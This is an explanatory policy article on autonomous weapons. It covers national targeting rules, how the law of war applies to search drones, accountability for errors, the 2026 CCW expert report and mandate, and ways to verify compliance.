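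Israel's military has said that its AI systems are tools for analysts and that people decide on the targets. This statement covers decision-support software but not weapons like the Israeli-made Harpy, which selects radars by itself. The scale of the software's use also makes people's role hard to assess. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 would be about 245 a day. The figure counts detections rather than attacks, so it doesn't measure how carefully officers reviewed the targets they struck.

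The table shows each state's position in early December 2026. "No public rule" means that no rule is publicly known, though the armed forces may have secret ones.

| State | Written rule | Official statement | Observed practice | Who must select the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 of 2023, with a revision overdue | A human is always in the loop for critical decisions | Crews select drone targets; some air defences can select their own | A person, unless the weapon passes the senior review, is exempt or has a waiver |
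| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | No fully autonomous weapons, and no plans for any | Crews select drone targets; some ship guns can fire automatically | A person or software, within limits that people set |
| Ukraine | No public rule as detailed as the American one | An operator makes the final decision on selection and engagement | Pilots select most targets; tests and some interceptors go further | A person, according to the ministry |
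| Russia | No public rule on selection | People keep control, in a form each state chooses | Some attack drones have probably selected their own targets | Not specified |
| China | No public rule on selection | Supports banning a very narrow class of weapons | Little public evidence from combat | Not specified |
| Israel | No public rule on selection | AI assists analysts, and people decide | AI detects targets in very large numbers; Harpy selects radars | A person, according to the military's account of its targeting software |

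## The law of war and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law binds every armed force, whatever its government has published about drones. Four of its general duties affect who or what may choose a target:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
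- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.
- Weapons review: before a state adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether the law would forbid some or all uses of it.

The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined. The first three duties still bind these countries, largely as customary law. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also requires them to review weapons, although the United States does so under its own rules.

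### One truck, two drones

Suppose a pilot marks a military truck 500 metres away and software steers the drone into it. In a second attack, an officer sends a drone to search a road by itself for half an hour, looking for military trucks.

| Duty | Pilot marks the truck | Drone searches for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Pilot judges this truck | Officer judges the class and the place; software matches objects to the class |
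| Proportionality | Pilot weighs the danger to people near this truck | Officer estimates the danger at places the drone has not yet reached |
| Verifying the target | Pilot looks before marking | Officer can check the class and the area, but not the individual truck |
| Calling off the attack | Possible while the link lasts | Possible if someone is watching over a link, or if software recognises a reason to stop |
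| Weapons review | Does the tracker stay on the marked object? | How often does the software attack the wrong object in places like this one? |

The law of war sets no maximum error rate. It forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so the same search drone might be lawful along an evacuated front but unlawful on a busy road.

Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose an officer sends 20 search drones and expects them to destroy 15 trucks and kill two civilians. That may be acceptable for the wave as a whole. But both civilians might die because one drone dives at an empty truck parked beside a family's car. A pilot who saw the car would have to weigh that strike separately and might have to hold off. If the whole wave counts as one attack, nobody has to weigh that strike separately.

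Lawyers also disagree about when the duty to verify ends. The ICRC holds that the people using the weapon must fulfil it before launch. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, concludes that the duty continues after launch. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging whether the target is lawful, and singling out the actual person or object. Nobody can complete the last step for a truck that the drone hasn't found yet. A proportionality judgement also depends on knowing the target, so the officer can't complete it before launch either.

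Sari's reading fits the treaty's wording better, because the duty concerns the objectives "to be attacked". But it could leave part of the verification to software that only compares an object with a stored description. The ICRC's reading keeps the whole duty with people, so either checking a class of target must count as enough, or search drones must be ruled out wherever civilian trucks use the same road.

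The duty to call off an attack has a similar gap, because a problem can't "become apparent" to an officer who receives no pictures. A pilot whose link fails can't see a problem either, but has already chosen the truck by then.

Software also complicates the weapons review. An update could quickly turn the first drone into the second, and a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when lawyers examined it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on the example of cyber weapons, which also change after adoption, to discuss when such a system needs a new review. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell whether they addressed the right questions.

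### Who answers for an error

If the search drone kills a farmer in a civilian truck, the state that launched it is responsible for any breach of the law, even if no one intended the death. Convicting a person is harder. Castellanos-Jankiewicz disputes the view that commanders answer for whatever they launch, pointing out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for an unforeseeable death.

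He is probably right about unforeseeable deaths, but the same gap exists when people make the mistake. A pilot who honestly and reasonably mistakes a farm truck for a military one commits no war crime. Also, many software errors are foreseeable. If the software wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian trucks and 100 civilian trucks will pass, the commander should expect about two false flags. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, knowing that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events can count as intending it.

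That gives a commander a bad reason not to ask about the error rate. Requiring testers to report it and commanders to read it before launch would do more for accountability than a general statement that humans remain responsible.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable. This makes sense if a company hid a defect, but much less sense if an army used a sound weapon in a place where nobody had tested it.

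### What the ICRC would ban and restrict

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for new binding rules. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand and predict, and those designed or used to target people. It would allow others only under these limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or air-defence radars.
- Users must limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
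- Users may employ them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

Supporters of a ban on weapons that target people argue that a person's legal status can change in a moment, whereas a tank remains a military object even when parked. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes unlawful to attack, but may look much the same to a sensor.

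The limit on targets would rule out ordinary cars as a target class, because they are military objectives only when soldiers use them. It would rule out propane tanks at a petrol station, the supposed target in Zaporizhzhia, for the same reason.

The proposal would probably allow a turret that shoots down drones under supervision, if its crew kept civilian aircraft and the people below out of danger. It would ban a drone that hunts for tanks without a link, because nobody could supervise it, but armies want such drones because the enemy jams links. The ban on targeting people would not protect a truck's crew, since the drone's formal target would be the truck.

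### The case against binding rules

Russia made the bluntest argument against further restrictions in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that there were no convincing arguments for restricting them further. The delegate also said these weapons could reduce the harm attacks do.

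The United States also opposes a binding treaty, though it has put more work into guidance. In 2022 it led a group of six countries, including Britain and Japan, in proposing voluntary principles and good practices. Supporters of this approach argue that an attack with a weapon that can't distinguish civilians is already illegal, so a ban would add little. Guidance can also change as the technology does. Sari records a related worry among delegations that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully.

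These are good arguments against a badly drafted treaty, but saying that existing law applies doesn't settle when verification ends or what counts as one attack. Each army can answer those questions in its own favour. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

Voluntary guidance could settle some of these questions if all the states that build the weapons adopted the same answers. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that governments are weighing a range of options besides a treaty or no action. But guidance that only explains existing law can't create the ban on targeting people, because the law lets armies attack enemy soldiers and doesn't expressly require a person to choose each one. States would have to agree to a new prohibition.

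### What counts as human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the weapons-review clause in Additional Protocol I, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. No treaty defines the phrase, and people use it for quite different standards.

On the strictest reading of human control, a person must choose or approve each target. A pilot who marks a truck meets that standard, but an automatic turret doesn't, even with an attentive supervisor. On a looser reading, limits set beforehand count as control if someone can watch and intervene, so the turret would be allowed. The loosest reading requires only that an informed commander set the class of target, the area and the time, which would allow a search drone with no communications link.

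The ability to choose a target and the ability to stop the attack don't always go together. The turret's supervisor can stop a shot at a target that software chose, while a pilot who picks a target and then loses the link can't stop the attack. A rule requiring human control over both the choice of target and the ability to stop the attack would prohibit much of today's terminal guidance.

The central disagreement is whether the law always requires direct human control or oversight during selection and engagement, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. The chair of the Geneva talks put this question to governments, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. American officials prefer the word "judgment", which more easily covers indirect control.

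A sensible standard would depend on what the person needs to know to make the legal judgements. For a turret firing at drones in closed airspace, well-chosen limits may be enough. If the target is a truck on a road that farmers also use, somebody has to look at it, though automation bias may lead them to accept the machine's choice without properly checking it.

### The text that the experts agreed

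States discuss these weapons under the CCW, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. After three informal meetings of experts, the parties set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. It formally adopted its report on 4 September 2026, although delegates had stopped the clock and the meeting ran into the next morning. According to his summary, the agreed elements define the weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies, and require human judgement and control. They also include measures on responsibility and measures to reduce risk, the latter based on a requirement that people can understand a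 weapon's use and expected effects.

The definition draws nearly the same line as the Pentagon's. The June draft that Sari quotes covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it. It excludes cases where the people responsible for an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that a "specific group" can be a formation those people have identified, but not a class of targets. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction. The definition therefore covers a drone that searches for trucks, but not one that attacks the truck its pilot has marked.

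The chair added that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not its intended purpose. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by describing a search function as an aid to pilots. A drone that can either search for targets itself or attack one marked by a pilot is harder to classify. Its capability brings it inside the definition, but a pilot who marks a truck has determined the specific target. The chair said only that states should read the sentences together.

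Sari points out another possible loophole. Because the definition joins identifying, selecting and engaging with "and", a weapon might fall outside it if a person automatically approves every target the machine proposes. He would return to the shorter phrase "select and engage", with "select" also covering identification, and examine which tasks people actually performed. That is an improvement, though someone would still have to decide when an approval was genuine.

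The agreed text was weaker than earlier drafts, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others. It says the final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and covered only humanitarian law rather than international law as a whole. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced many of the changes at the last minute.

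Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and didn't require constant direct human control. It also said the work should never become the basis for a binding treaty. In August, the ICRC (2026) had praised the draft for capturing where states agreed but said it still lacked several critical elements. A writer in Articles of War, a blog on military law, concluded that the final report did little more than restate existing law.

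That seems a fair description of most of the duties in it. The definition is more useful, because states that disagree about a treaty can now at least argue about the same weapons.

### The October vote and the November mandate

Support for negotiations grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 42 states considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 percent of its members.

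On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on the subject in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate a legal instrument. Committee votes aren't binding, and many governments that voted yes may still disagree about what a treaty should prohibit.

In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) describes two timetables proposed before the Review Conference. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the relevant committee, proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

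The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on the 21st without a commitment to either. At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Reuters, as relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which has tested weapons of this kind, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua.

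Under the compromise, the expert group must "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, Anews reports. Switzerland's foreign ministry also welcomed the result. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The objecting states avoided committing to binding rules. Russia had said in September that the expert group should remain a forum for discussions.

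The choice of verb probably matters less than the campaigners suggest, because under the consensus rule a single state could also have blocked a treaty at the end of formal negotiations. The mandate does give supporters a date by which to judge whether the CCW can produce a treaty. The CCW adopted a binding ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995.

If the Geneva talks fail in 2028, willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the countries that build most of these drones would probably stay out. The mine ban helped make mines much less acceptable, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them reconsider their defences. A weaker text that Russia and the United States followed might protect more people in the next few years, but only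 if it restricted something they currently do.

### How anyone could check

Limits on autonomy are harder to inspect than limits on mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse. Inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone attacks only what a pilot marks or searches for targets itself, because the same airframe, camera and computer can run either kind of software. Even if they read the code, its owner could load another version after they left. The CCW has no inspectors in any case, and Türkiye said in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

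That leaves evidence from attacks. Wreckage can be revealing, as it was in Zaporizhzhia, but investigators need luck. Suppose one drone in 20 fails to explode and investigators recover half of those with readable software. The chance of getting at least one readable computer is then

1 − 0.975ⁿ,

where n is the number of drones. It is about 14 percent for a group of six and 92 percent for 100 drones. Wreckage is therefore much better at exposing a weapon that an army uses routinely than at explaining one attack.

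Records could fill part of this gap. When a pilot marks a truck, the ground station can save the picture, the time and the pilot's identity, where the explosion can't destroy them. For a search drone, it can save the permitted target class, area and hours, and the software version. If a pilot did mark the target, an army accused of letting a machine choose it could then produce the record.

Armies can, however, falsify or withhold their targeting records. If they deposited a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body, it would expose later changes without revealing the contents. It wouldn't expose a log that was false from the start, and few governments would show an enemy their targeting records during a war. A treaty could still require states to keep the records for their own courts and for investigations after the war.

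Rules about targets and places are easier to check than rules about human control. If investigators find a drone with no means of contact and software trained to recognise ordinary cars, they can establish that it was built to attack cars unsupervised, even if they don't know what a commander was thinking. This is a reason to prefer the ICRC's limits to a general promise of meaningful control, though neither would let inspectors find a forbidden mode before an army uses it.
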